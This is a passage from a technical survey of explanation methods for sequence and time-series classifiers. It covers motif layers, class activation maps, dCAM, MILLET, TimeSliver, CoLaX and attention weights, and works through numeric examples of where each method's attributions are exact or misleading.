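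The layers after this comparison are linear, so Ditz and colleagues can follow the weights from each position to each class. They define a position's importance for a class as the average of the positive weights connecting the two, and they average the motifs with positive weights to show the pattern the model detects there. Both averages leave out negative weights, so the importance scores do not show a position's full contribution to a logit.

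The synthetic data consisted of 1,000 DNA sequences. Half had one motif near position 20, and the other half had a different motif near position 80. The network recovered both motifs and both regions. This was a fairly easy test, since each class had a single motif in a nearly fixed place.

The first task on real data was to predict from a virus's proteins whether HIV resists a drug. Accuracy was 0.92, 0.89 and 0.91 for three classes of drugs, against 0.91, 0.88 and 0.89 when the researchers replaced the motif layer with an ordinary convolutional one. Making the model readable therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy. Of the ten positions that the model ranked highest for each drug class, nine, eight and seven were known sites of resistance mutations. The motifs in this task were only one amino acid long, so the task tested whether the model finds the right positions more than whether it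 learns longer patterns.

The explanations also showed that the model mistakenly treated asparagine at position 88 as a sign of resistance to the drug nelfinavir, although asparagine is the normal amino acid there. In one resistant virus that the model wrongly labelled as susceptible, the explanation marked three positions as signs of resistance. Two of them were real resistance mutations, which could have given an expert reason not to trust the prediction.

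On the second task, finding the sites where cells cut and rejoin RNA, the network did about as well as earlier methods on one benchmark. On the other benchmark, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65 for both types of site, while the best earlier results were 0.32 and 0.42. Ditz and colleagues leave the use of several motif layers to future work.

### Why depth makes filters harder to read

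In a deeper network, a first-layer filter has no single weight for each class. Its output passes through further filters and non-linear steps, so the same motif can favour a class in one context and count against it in another. Filters in later layers respond to combinations of earlier outputs, and pooling makes it hard to trace their responses back to exact letters. Motif discovery from attributions avoids part of this problem because it starts from the effect on the output.

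Even small networks can differ in how readable they are. In *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation*, Thompson, Martín and colleagues (2025) measured whether more than 100,000 random protein fragments clump together, as proteins do in Alzheimer's disease. Their network, CANYA, has 100 filters followed by an attention layer, which lets motifs interact. On about 7,000 new fragments, it had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.707 for the best earlier method.

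CANYA's developers trained the model 100 times and scored each version on how strongly the short patterns it used, or motifs, stood out from the background. Among the 50 best-performing versions, this score had almost no correlation with predictive performance (−0.06). They could therefore choose a version with clear motifs without giving up accuracy, but the other versions may use different motifs.

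*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses statistical tests to choose which filters in a deep network to examine. The method, CUTTIE, first measures how much each filter contributes to each class and subtracts the filter's average over all classes, which removes evidence that all classes share equally. It then groups filters with similar contributions and tests whether each group carries information, absent from the rest of the layer, about the real differences between classes. If a group passes, CUTTIE tests smaller groups within it. The procedure limits the probability of making any false discoveries.

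In a simulation with 32 filters, the network used eight that detected relevant motifs and eight "shortcuts" that had no bearing on the true outcome. Ranking filters by their contributions selected at least one wrong filter in almost every run. CUTTIE kept the rate of such errors close to the intended 5%, and with at least 2,000 sequences it found nearly all the relevant filters that the network used.

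The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 filters in five convolutional layers. Those in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while those in layers two to four were often relevant to several related types, such as nerve cells. A deep filter may therefore separate a group of classes from the rest without separating the classes within the group.

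By design, CUTTIE excludes shortcuts, because it tests filters against the measured accessibility rather than the network's own output. This is useful to a biologist looking for real motifs. But someone checking whether the network relies on the wrong evidence would need both the filters that CUTTIE leaves out and the ranking by contribution.

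## Class activation maps and time series networks built to be explained

If a deep convolutional network averages the output of each of its last filters over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer, those filters have a fixed weight for each class, unlike the first filters. Each class's logit then splits exactly into one contribution per position, and these contributions form the class activation map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the method for images and showed that a network trained only to classify pictures, without bounding boxes, could also locate the objects in them.

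### From average pooling to a map

Let A(m, i) be the output of the last layer's filter m at time step i, in a series of n steps. Global average pooling replaces each filter's outputs with their mean, so the logit of class c is

z(c) = b(c) + Σ w(c, m) × [(1/n) Σ A(m, i)], with the first sum over filters and the second over time steps

where w(c, m) is the class's weight for filter m and b(c) is a constant called the bias. The weight is the same at every time step, so the two sums can change places:

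z(c) = b(c) + (1/n) Σ M(c, i), where M(c, i) = Σ w(c, m) A(m, i)

M is the class activation map. Its mean plus the bias is the logit, and subtracting two classes' maps gives an exact breakdown of their logit difference. Suppose a network has two filters, four time steps and no biases:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
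| **Map for A (weights 1 and 1)** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Map for B (weights 1 and −1)** | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **A rather than B** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Step 2 is shared evidence and makes up half of A's map, but step 3 accounts for the whole difference between the classes. Software that sets negative values to zero before subtracting would discard the evidence against B and report only 4 at step 3.

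A single class's map is as ambiguous as a single logit. Raising both classes' weights for filter 2 by 1 changes B's map to (0, 4, 0, 0) but leaves the contrast and the probabilities unchanged.

### Blurred locations and missing channels

The 4 at step 3 may not come from the reading at step 3, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values. One network in the experiments described below has nine convolutional layers, whose filter lengths of 8, 5 and 3 steps repeat three times. Each value in its last layer can therefore depend on 40 consecutive readings. A narrow spike in the recording can produce a broad peak on the map, and a peak can be some distance from the readings that caused it.

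An ordinary map also can't show which channel mattered, because the first layer's filters combine all the channels. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with sensor recordings of two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear. The map marks the time window that identifies the stroke, but marks it for every sensor.

A simple solution is to run each filter over one channel at a time, which gives every channel its own map. Boniol and colleagues call this version cCAM. In cCAM, no filter compares two channels, so the network can't learn a class that depends on two signals rising at the same moment.

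### How dCAM separates the channels

dCAM keeps filters that read all the channels together and works out each channel's role by changing their order. For a recording with D channels, it works as follows:

1. **Build a stack of reordered copies.** Each copy, or row, contains all D channels, shifted by one place relative to the row before. With three channels, the orders are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The network trains on these stacks.
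2. **Compute a class activation map for each row.** A high value means that this order of channels produced a strong response, but it doesn't say which channel was responsible.
3. **File the values by channel and place.** The value for the order 2-3-1 goes under "channel 2 in first place", "channel 3 in second place" and "channel 1 in third place".
4. **Shuffle and average.** The method repeats steps 1 to 3 for many random orders of the channels, without retraining, and averages the values filed under each heading.
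5. **Measure how much the place matters.** If moving a channel changes the response, the network is using that channel.

The score of channel d at time step t is

dCAM(d, t) = variance of channel d's D averages at t × mean of all channels' averages at t

up to a constant factor. The variance picks out the channel and the mean picks out the time.

For example, suppose there are three channels, and at one time step the map has a value of 6 whenever channel 1 is in first place and 0 otherwise. Over all possible orders, channel 1's averages in first, second and third place are 6, 0 and 0, with a variance of 8. Channel 2's averages are 0, 3 and 3, because channel 1 is in first place half of the time when channel 2 is not. Their variance is 2, so channel 2 gets some credit despite being irrelevant, though it still ranks below channel 1. This error shrinks quickly as channels are added. With ten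 channels, the relevant one would score 81 times as high as each of the others.

The formula also doesn't preserve the exact sum. Doubling a class's output weights doubles its ordinary map but multiplies its dCAM scores by eight, because the variance quadruples and the mean doubles. A channel that lowers the response has as much variance as one that raises it, so the scores don't show the direction of a channel's effect. For the same reasons, subtracting two classes' dCAM scores doesn't explain the gap between their logits. To contrast two classes, one would have to subtract their ordinary maps after step 2 and then continue with the remaining steps.

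Ten channels can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so Boniol and colleagues use a random sample of 100. Each prediction also processes D rows instead of one, so with ten channels, one explanation takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, though the shuffled versions can run in parallel. More channels require more shuffles for a good result.

### How well dCAM finds planted patterns

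On 23 public datasets, reordering the channels didn't reduce accuracy much and sometimes raised it. A residual network (ResNet) had an average accuracy of 0.793 with reordering, 0.766 in its ordinary form and 0.747 with separate channels. Reordering lowered the average for InceptionTime, another network, from 0.735 to 0.723.

Boniol and colleagues then planted short patterns in artificial recordings. In the "presence" task, only one class contained patterns, in two random channels. In the "timing" task, both classes contained them, and the classes differed only in whether the patterns in two channels occurred at the same time. The table shows results for ResNets on recordings built from measurements of starlight. The last four columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map:

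| Task | Channels | Accuracy with reordering | Ordinary map | cCAM | dCAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Presence | 100 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Timing | 10 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Timing | 20 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Timing | 40 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Timing | 100 | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

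cCAM is clearly better than dCAM when each channel can be judged separately, although Boniol and colleagues describe dCAM as the only viable solution for recordings with several channels. dCAM's advantage is on the timing task, where cCAM does no better than chance. That advantage fades at 40 channels, but there the network barely beats guessing between two classes, so there is little for a map to explain. The maps were usually poor when the network still classified only a small share of the shuffled versions correctly, so a low share can serve as a warning, though a high share didn't guarantee a good map.

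In a case study, dCAM explained a network that identifies novice surgeons from 76 sensors on a surgical robot. Earlier research with ordinary class activation maps had singled out one gesture, pulling the suture with the left hand. dCAM linked this gesture to the angle of the left gripper. Boniol and colleagues also averaged the scores by sensor and gesture over all the novices. Averaging by gesture avoids the alignment problem of class-level summaries, because a gesture is recognisable whenever it occurs.

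An independent comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable to dCAM. It used recordings of people doing a military press, with eight channels for the heights of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. dCAM ranked the two hip channels first, although experts consider them the least informative and classifiers trained on a single hip channel had the lowest accuracy. SHAP, applied to a different classifier, ROCKET, ranked the hips last. It also did much better than dCAM in a test that altered the highest-ranked parts of the recordings, but it took 24 hours, compared with 15 minutes for dCAM.

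This comparison doesn't prove that dCAM explained its network wrongly. The two methods explained different classifiers, and dCAM's classifier was less accurate (0.79 against 0.83), so that classifier may really have relied on the hips. The alteration test measured the accuracy of three other classifiers. One of them was also a ROCKET model, which favours an explanation of ROCKET. On a second dataset, of people jumping, random scores came within 0.01 of SHAP's result, so the test could hardly separate good explanations from bad ones.

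### MILLET: a prediction at every time step

dCAM recovers information from a network after training. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, instead require the network to make a class prediction at every time step on the way to its overall prediction. Their framework, MILLET, borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to whole bags of items and the model has to learn which items account for them. Here the recording is the bag and the time steps are the items.

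MILLET replaces global average pooling with one of four alternatives. Let h(i) be the network's feature vector at step i, Wh + b the linear classifier, and a(i) an attention value between 0 and 1 that the network computes from h(i):

- Attention pooling classifies the mean of a(i)h(i).
- Instance pooling takes the mean of Wh(i) + b.
- Additive pooling takes the mean of Wa(i)h(i) + b.
- Conjunctive pooling, the new proposal, takes the mean of a(i) × (Wh(i) + b).

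Attention pooling shows only a(i), which is the same for every class. The other three produce a separate map for each class.

Instance pooling, which classifies each step and then averages the predictions, is less new than it looks. Because the classifier is linear, this gives the same logit as averaging the features first, as long as the weights are the same. Early and colleagues note that instance pooling only swaps the order of the two operations. Each step's prediction is the class activation map's value at that step plus the bias. Additive and conjunctive pooling differ only in whether attention also scales the bias.

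With conjunctive pooling, the values in each class's map average exactly to that class's logit, so subtracting one class's map from another's gives each time step's contribution to the difference between their logits. Both classes share the same attention value at each step, so attention can shrink a step's contribution to this difference but can't reverse its sign.

MILLET also gives the network information about each step's position, randomly switches off some features during training, and pads the ends of the series by repeating the boundary values. Padding with zeros had created a false signal that drew the explanations towards the start and end.

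### How MILLET performed

On 85 public datasets, conjunctive pooling raised the mean accuracy of three kinds of network from 0.841 to 0.846. The best version, based on InceptionTime, reached 0.856, close to the 0.857 and 0.860 of two leading classifiers that don't produce class maps. Producing these maps therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy.

To test the explanations, Early and colleagues removed the highest-ranked time steps, up to half of each series, and measured how much more the class's score fell than when they removed time steps in random order. They report 6.00 for MILLET and 5.71 for ordinary class activation maps, but the 6.00 uses whichever pooling method did best for each kind of network. Conjunctive pooling alone scored 5.76, almost the same as the ordinary maps.

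They also created a dataset of artificial web traffic with ten classes and 1,008 time steps, in which they knew where the deciding patterns were. With InceptionTime, the results were:

| Explanation | Effect of removing top-ranked steps | Ranking of planted steps (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class activation map | 12.47 | 0.707 |
| Instance pooling | 13.19 | 0.704 |
| Additive pooling | 10.27 | 0.684 |
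| Conjunctive pooling | 11.10 | 0.694 |
| Attention pooling | −1.60 | 0.420 |

The ordinary map outperformed conjunctive pooling on both measures. With the other two networks, the best MILLET version had a clearer lead in the removal test. SHAP did worse on average than a random order, but it used only 500 samples for 1,008 features. It was more than 800 times slower in a separate timing test.

An ablation study suggests that the new pooling isn't the main source of MILLET's gains. Early and colleagues added the changes one at a time on the three datasets where accuracy had improved most. The new pooling lowered the average explanation score from 1.59 to 1.37, and position information lowered it to 0.84. The new padding then raised it to 2.06, and randomly switching off features raised it to 3.16. Early and colleagues didn't test whether the last two changes would help an ordinary network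 just as much.

The individual maps can still be informative. In a recording of a washing machine's power use, MILLET marked long periods just above zero as evidence for "washing machine" and short spikes as evidence against it. For tumble dryers, similar spikes were the main supporting evidence. In the web traffic data, the network sometimes missed an artificial peak and predicted "none". In some of these cases, the map for "peak" was positive in exactly the right place, which a map of the predicted class alone wouldn't have shown. The network had therefore detected the pattern, but not strongly enough to change its decision.

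### TimeSliver: a sum over short segments

MILLET's time steps still have wide receptive fields. TimeSliver (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), built for recordings with several channels, restricts each contribution to one short segment. It describes segment k in two ways. A single convolutional layer computes learned features Q(k, j). A fixed procedure sorts each channel's readings into bins, such as low, medium and high, and records the share of the segment's readings in each bin, Z(k, i). If four of five readings are low and one is high, the shares are 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

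The network multiplies every share by every learned feature and adds up the products over all segments:

P(i, j) = Σ Z(k, i) Q(k, j), with the sum running over the segments k

A linear layer then turns P into logits. Since both steps are linear in the products, the logit is again an exact sum:

z(c) = b(c) + Σ r(c, k), where r(c, k) = Σ W(c, i, j) Z(k, i) Q(k, j)

Here r(c, k) is segment k's contribution to class c, summed over all pairs of i and j. Subtracting one class's r from another's gives an exact contrast between the two classes.

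However, TimeSliver doesn't report r. For each pair (i, j), it separates the products that raise the predicted class's logit from those that lower it. It divides each product by the largest in its group, multiplies by the size of the weight, and adds up the results over all pairs to give each segment a positive and a negative attribution. Pandey and colleagues rescale this way so that large but irrelevant readings don't dominate.

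The rescaling can change the ranking. Suppose two pairs each have a weight of 1. Segment 1's products are 10 and 0.1, and segment 2's are 5 and 0.2. The segments contribute 10.1 and 5.2 to the logit, but both have a positive attribution of 1.5. The published attributions therefore don't add up to the logit, even though the architecture would allow attributions that do.

TimeSliver averaged 75.6% accuracy across 26 public datasets, compared with 74.3% for the best alternatives. It did well on electrical signals from the body but was behind InceptionTime on motion recordings (90.9% against 96.4%). On four artificial datasets, its positive attributions located the planted patterns with scores of 0.94 to 0.99, while the best other method on each scored 0.67 to 0.96.

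The methods' results were closer on real recordings. Pandey and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked time steps and retrained four kinds of network on them. For brain recordings during sleep, the area under the accuracy curve, with up to 20% of the time steps kept, was 14.52 for TimeSliver and 14.24 for integrated gradients. Most of the competing methods explained a separate convolutional network, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the explanations.

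Evidence for the negative attributions comes mainly from the sleep data. Zeroing the 2% of time steps with the strongest negative attributions raised the predicted class's logit by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients. The same test changed the logit by −0.07 on animal sounds and 0.02 on engine recordings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that most of these recordings contain no evidence against the predicted class. The method may instead have failed to find such evidence, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

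### A post hoc comparison from November 2026

Methods that explain an existing network have also improved. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, November 2026) is based on the observation that the same pattern can mean different things in different recordings. For example, a spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise but not at rest. CoLaX learns a set of typical short patterns and a representation of the whole recording, and uses both to choose which segments to examine. It then computes the segments' Shapley values from the outputs of the classifier under study.

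Zhang and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on four artificial datasets and one set of heart recordings. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for five of the nine, with the artificial datasets averaged:

| Method | Artificial data | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|
| MILLET | 0.206 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.314 | 0.418 |
| TimeX++ | 0.410 | 0.660 |
| ShapeX | 0.685 | 0.723 |
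| CoLaX | 0.888 | 0.741 |

ShapeX also computes Shapley values for typical patterns but doesn't take the whole recording into account. It did better than CoLaX on two other measures for the heart recordings. Context seems to matter a great deal on the artificial data. CoLaX's average there fell from 0.888 to 0.637 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights it adapts to each recording with fixed ones.

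MILLET, which is interpretable by design, scored below integrated gradients on all five datasets. This suggests that it is a poor tool for locating the deciding patterns, but it isn't evidence that its maps misstate its own logits. The test compares each map with the locations of those patterns, not with what a network used, and MILLET's network may have relied on only part of each pattern. It did so in the web traffic data, where it mostly marked the start and end of one kind of disturbance. MILLET's maps are also part of its own network's computation, so they can't explain the transformers under study, which compute their predictions differently. The comparison didn't include TimeSliver.

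CoLaX explains only the predicted class. It also takes the absolute value of each Shapley value, so its final map doesn't show whether a segment supported that class or counted against it.

### What "interpretable by design" guarantees

The contributions from class activation maps, conjunctive pooling and TimeSliver's r sum exactly to the logit, minus any separate bias. This holds for every input and requires no sampling or choice of baseline. Neither dCAM's scores nor TimeSliver's published attributions have this property.

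The guarantee applies to the network's internal features but doesn't establish where in the recording they came from. In the four-step example, suppose the last convolutional layers moved both filters' responses to step 1, so that each filter's output became (4, 0, 0, 0). The means would still be 1, so the logits and probabilities wouldn't change. A's map would become (8, 0, 0, 0), and so would the contrast between A and B. Both maps would be exact but highlight the wrong place. Comparing classes doesn't help, because the shift affects both. Training doesn't discourage the shift either, since the loss depends only on the means. MILLET's problem with zero padding was a mild case, in which an exact map highlighted something other than the recording.

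TimeSliver reduces this risk because its learned features depend only on their own segment. However, the logit is a sum over segments, so a pattern in one segment can't change the effect of a pattern in another, as "not" reverses "good". The network can only require both patterns together by making neither sufficient alone. Longer segments would allow more patterns to interact, but on one artificial dataset, explanations became less accurate when segments were longer than ten steps, because the whole segment received credit for a small part of it.

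Even a well-located contribution may be hard to interpret. A map can show that step 3 favours A over B by 8 without showing whether the filter responded to a rising slope, a high value or a combination of two channels. Integrated gradients can trace that 8 back to individual readings, but the result again depends on a baseline.

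## Attention weights as explanations of a class

Class activation maps rely on average pooling, which gives every position equal weight in a class's logit. With attention pooling, the network computes the weights from the input, so a few words of a long text can make up most of the summary that reaches the output layer. These weights are positive and sum to one, which makes them easy to draw as a heat map, and researchers have often presented such maps as explanations. But an attention weight only shows how much a position adds to the summary, not which class the position supports, or even whether it counts for or against the predicted class.

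### Weights and contributions

Let h(i) be the network's feature vector at position i. A small part of the network gives each position a score s(i), and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), with the sum running over all positions j

The weighted average of the feature vectors, v = Σ a(i) h(i), then goes to the output layer. If that layer is linear, each class's logit again splits into one contribution per position:

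z(c) = b(c) + Σ a(i) e(c, i), where e(c, i) = w(c) · h(i)

Here w(c) stands for the class's output weights, b(c) for its bias, and e(c, i) for the evidence for class c at position i. Only the evidence depends on the class. For example, suppose a sequence has three positions and the model chooses between classes P and Q, with no biases:

| | Attention weight | Evidence for P | Contribution to P | Evidence for Q | Contribution to Q | P rather than Q |
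|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | 1.0 | | 0.3 | | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A heat map of the attention weights would highlight position 1. But position 1 lowers the logits of P and Q by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. P has the higher logit because of position 2. The heat map would look the same for Q, since both classes share one set of weights.

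The signs of these contributions depend on what counts as zero evidence. Because the weights always sum to one, adding 2 to every position's evidence for P and subtracting 2 from P's bias would leave P's logit unchanged for every input. But position 1's contribution would rise from −0.7 to 0.7. Removing a position avoids this ambiguity. If position j disappears and the other weights grow in proportion to fill the gap, the logit changes by

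a(j) / (1 − a(j)) × (m(c) − e(c, j)), where m(c) = Σ a(i) e(c, i) is the average evidence

Removing position 1 raises P's logit from 0.3 to 3.33, so the position counted against P. Removing it also widens the gap between P and Q from 0.2 to 0.67, because the other two positions now have larger shares of the attention.

The formula also implies that attention hardly matters when all positions have similar evidence. Every e(c, j) is then close to the average, so removing even the most heavily weighted position changes little.

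### LAXCAT: weights for channels and intervals

LAXCAT, a classifier for recordings with several channels, combines convolution with two kinds of attention. Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, first run a separate convolutional layer over each channel, which produces a feature vector f(j, t) for channel j in time interval t. The network then averages twice:

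h(t) = Σ a(j, t) f(j, t), with the sum running over channels

v = Σ β(t) h(t), with the sum running over intervals

The explanation is the product a(j, t) × β(t). If an interval has a weight of 0.5 and a channel has a weight of 0.4 within it, that channel gets 0.2 for that interval. The products sum to one over the whole recording and are the same for every class.

Attention helps LAXCAT to classify. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced both kinds of attention with plain averages, accuracy in predicting the next morning's air pollution in Beijing fell from 50.7% to 40.3%. LAXCAT also outperformed two recurrent networks with attention on all the datasets tested. On recordings of epileptic seizures, for example, it scored 76.6%, while the better of the two scored 72.2%.

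The evidence for the explanations is weaker. In an artificial test with three channels, only one class had a square wave, in the first channel. LAXCAT placed 10.9% of its attention on the wave, against 7.9% for one of the other networks. But uniform attention would place 11% there if the wave lasted a third of the recording, and the paper doesn't give the typical length. In a second test, the network classified brain signals by whether someone was moving the left or right fist. Hsieh and colleagues counted attention as correct if it fell on seven of the 15 channels during the second half of the recording. Uniform attention would place about 23% there, and LAXCAT placed 24.2%.

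The artificial test also illustrates the limits of shared weights. In the published examples, LAXCAT concentrated on the first channel for both classes, whether or not the recording contained a wave. This is sensible, since the network needs that channel to identify either class, but the map shows only where the deciding information is, not which class it supports. Attention looks more class-specific in the brain recordings. In the four examples shown, it was highest on the right side of the brain for left-hand movements and on the left side for right-hand movements, which matches how the brain controls the body. This difference comes from the recordings, since the network has no separate weights for "left" and "right".

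### Read2Pheno: attention averaged by class

Averaging shared attention weights over the sequences of each class can make the weights look like explanations of that class. *Learning, visualizing and exploring 16S rRNA structure* (Zhao, Woloszynek and colleagues, 2021) does this with Read2Pheno, a network that classifies short stretches of bacterial DNA, called reads. The reads come from the 16S rRNA gene, which biologists use to tell bacteria apart. In the main example, each read has 100 letters and the network predicts which of five body sites it came from. Convolutional layers detect local patterns, a recurrent layer passes information along the read in both directions, and attention pooling takes a weighted average of the result.

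In one case study, Zhao and colleagues looked at *Prevotella*, a group of bacteria found in the gut, in the mouth and on the skin. They averaged the attention weights over the reads that the network assigned to each site. For gut reads, attention was highest in the middle, where these reads tend to have the letters GAGA at positions 56 to 59, with a C shortly before and another shortly after. Skin reads also tend to have the two Cs, and mouth reads tend to have GAGA, so only the combination is unique to the gut.

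The average attention map marks this whole region without distinguishing its parts. A contrastive attribution might show that GAGA separates gut from skin and that the two Cs separate gut from mouth. Attention weights can't show this because they don't include the evidence for each site.

The recurrent layer also lets the feature vector at position 56 contain information from anywhere in the read, so a high weight there doesn't prove that the letters at that position mattered. Zhao and colleagues call the maps an approximation because the weights come from features of nine-letter stretches, not of single letters.

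Attention also made little difference to accuracy, as the network correctly classified 74.2% of reads in cross-validation both with and without it. The attention maps varied between models trained on different amounts of data, although those for body sites highlighted similar regions. In a second task, the network predicted whether reads came from patients with Crohn's disease. For the bacteria *Blautia*, its balanced accuracy was 39.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. An attention map may still describe what that network does, but it's poor evidence about the disease.

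The researchers had no verified list of mutations to compare with the maps. Their most convincing result comes from a network they trained to identify 495 groups of bacteria from full-length genes. When they averaged its attention for one group, *Pseudomonas*, the average was spread over wide regions, because insertions and deletions shift the same pattern to different positions. After they aligned the sequences, the average narrowed to a few sites, and its peak was more than ten times as high. The network had evidently learned to find the same patterns wherever they occurred.

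### CAML: separate weights for each label

Label-specific attention gives each class its own weights over the positions. A well-known example is CAML, a convolutional network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns medical codes for diagnoses and procedures. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, reasoned that the evidence for a code often sits in a short phrase, and that different codes depend on different phrases. After one convolutional layer, CAML computes

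a(c, i) = exp(u(c) · h(i)) / Σ exp(u(c) · h(j))

v(c) = Σ a(c, i) h(i)

p(c) = σ(w(c) · v(c) + b(c))

where σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns each code's logit into a probability. Each code has two learned vectors. The first, u(c), determines where the attention goes, and the second, w(c), determines what the features there count for. A position's contribution to the code's logit is a(c, i) × w(c) · h(i).

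CAML learns u(c) and w(c) separately, so the position with the most attention does not necessarily have the strongest evidence for the code. It always would if the two vectors were the same. The three-position example could also describe a single CAML code, with the highest attention weight on evidence against that code.

Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 summaries of intensive-care stays, with 8,922 possible codes and an average of 16 per summary. Precision at 8 is the share of a summary's eight highest-scoring codes that are correct, and micro-F1 is the F1 score over all pairs of summaries and codes:

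| Model (2018) | Precision at 8 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.542 | 0.272 |
| Convolutional network with max-pooling | 0.581 | 0.419 |
| Recurrent network | 0.585 | 0.417 |
| CAML | 0.709 | 0.539 |

CAML still had difficulty with rare codes, and its F1 score was only 0.088 when every code counted equally. On a smaller task with the 50 most common codes, the network with max-pooling was slightly better than CAML, with a micro-F1 of 0.625 against 0.614. Separate attention may therefore help mostly when there are many labels and enough data, though Mullenbach and colleagues suspect that CAML's settings didn't suit the smaller dataset.

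### Codes that don't compete

CAML makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each code, and a patient can have both pneumonia and heart failure. An explanation of the pneumonia code should therefore usually contrast it with its absence rather than with heart failure. An attribution of the code's logit already makes that contrast, as with the single output of a spam filter.

The ambiguity of single logits in a softmax classifier doesn't arise here either, because adding the same function to every logit changes the sigmoid probabilities. Subtracting one code's contributions from another's can still explain why one ranked above the other, which matters if a hospital reviews only the top eight codes.

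### What the physician's ratings measured

To evaluate the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues took 100 predicted codes and extracted the most important four-word phrase according to each of four methods, plus five words of context on either side. A physician, who didn't know which method had produced which phrase, marked those that adequately explained the code and could label especially good ones "highly informative".

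| Source of the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

The second method looks for the phrase most similar to the official description of the code. It doesn't use a classifier, so its phrases can be faithful to one only by accident. The physician still rated them about as highly as CAML's, so the test measured plausibility. The comparison somewhat favoured the similarity method, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no matching phrase, about 12% of all summary-code pairs.

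In one example, for a code meaning systolic heart failure, CAML selected a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician didn't mark as informative. Logistic regression selected one that mentioned "systolic dysfunction". CAML's passage is less plausible, but it might still be the more faithful explanation of its own model if CAML relied on an association between valve disease and heart failure.

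Later systems used the same idea. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) describes a system that surpassed a human baseline in accuracy. It used label-specific attention to select key sentences, and people with and without training in medical coding then judged those sentences. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, conclude that such a system still needs professional coders, given the state of explanation methods.

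*An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (Hu and Teng, 2021) adds more filters to a CAML-style network so that it can learn phrases that matter to only one code. The paper distinguishes these from phrases such as "experience fever", which support many diagnoses. It explains the network by assuming that each filter detects one kind of phrase and that the highest attention weight marks the most important phrase for a code. Research on simpler text classifiers found filters that detect several kinds of phrase, which casts doubt on the first assumption, and the separate vectors u(c) and w(c) undermine the second.

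### Comparing weights between labels

Subtracting one label's attention map from another's fails for the same reason as subtracting rescaled attribution maps. Each label's weights sum to one, regardless of how much evidence the text contains. If a label has one decisive phrase, that phrase may get a weight of 0.9, while ten equally good phrases for another label get 0.1 each. Even when the text contains no support for a label, the label's weights still sum to one, so some part of the text must receive weight.

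Suppose a summary contains the words "cough" and "infiltrate" (a shadow on a chest X-ray), and a model with label-specific attention scores two diagnoses:

| | Pneumonia: weight | Evidence | Contribution | Bronchitis: weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| infiltrate | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | 1.0 | | 3.4 | 1.0 | | 0.4 |

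The word "cough" has four times as much weight for bronchitis as for pneumonia, so the attention maps suggest that it favours bronchitis. But its contributions show that it slightly favours pneumonia, by 0.2. The differences between the two labels' weights are −0.6 and 0.6, which add up to zero, as they must for any two labels. They therefore can't account for the gap of 3.0 between the logits. The differences between the contributions are 0.2 and 2.8, which add up to exactly 3.0.

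### Can different weights give the same prediction?

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention explains predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions mainly on recurrent networks that read the text in both directions before the attention layer. The tasks included text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

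For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this with two other rankings, one by the size of the gradient and one by how much the output changed without the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.37 means that two rankings without ties put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the average for texts that the model assigned to each class:

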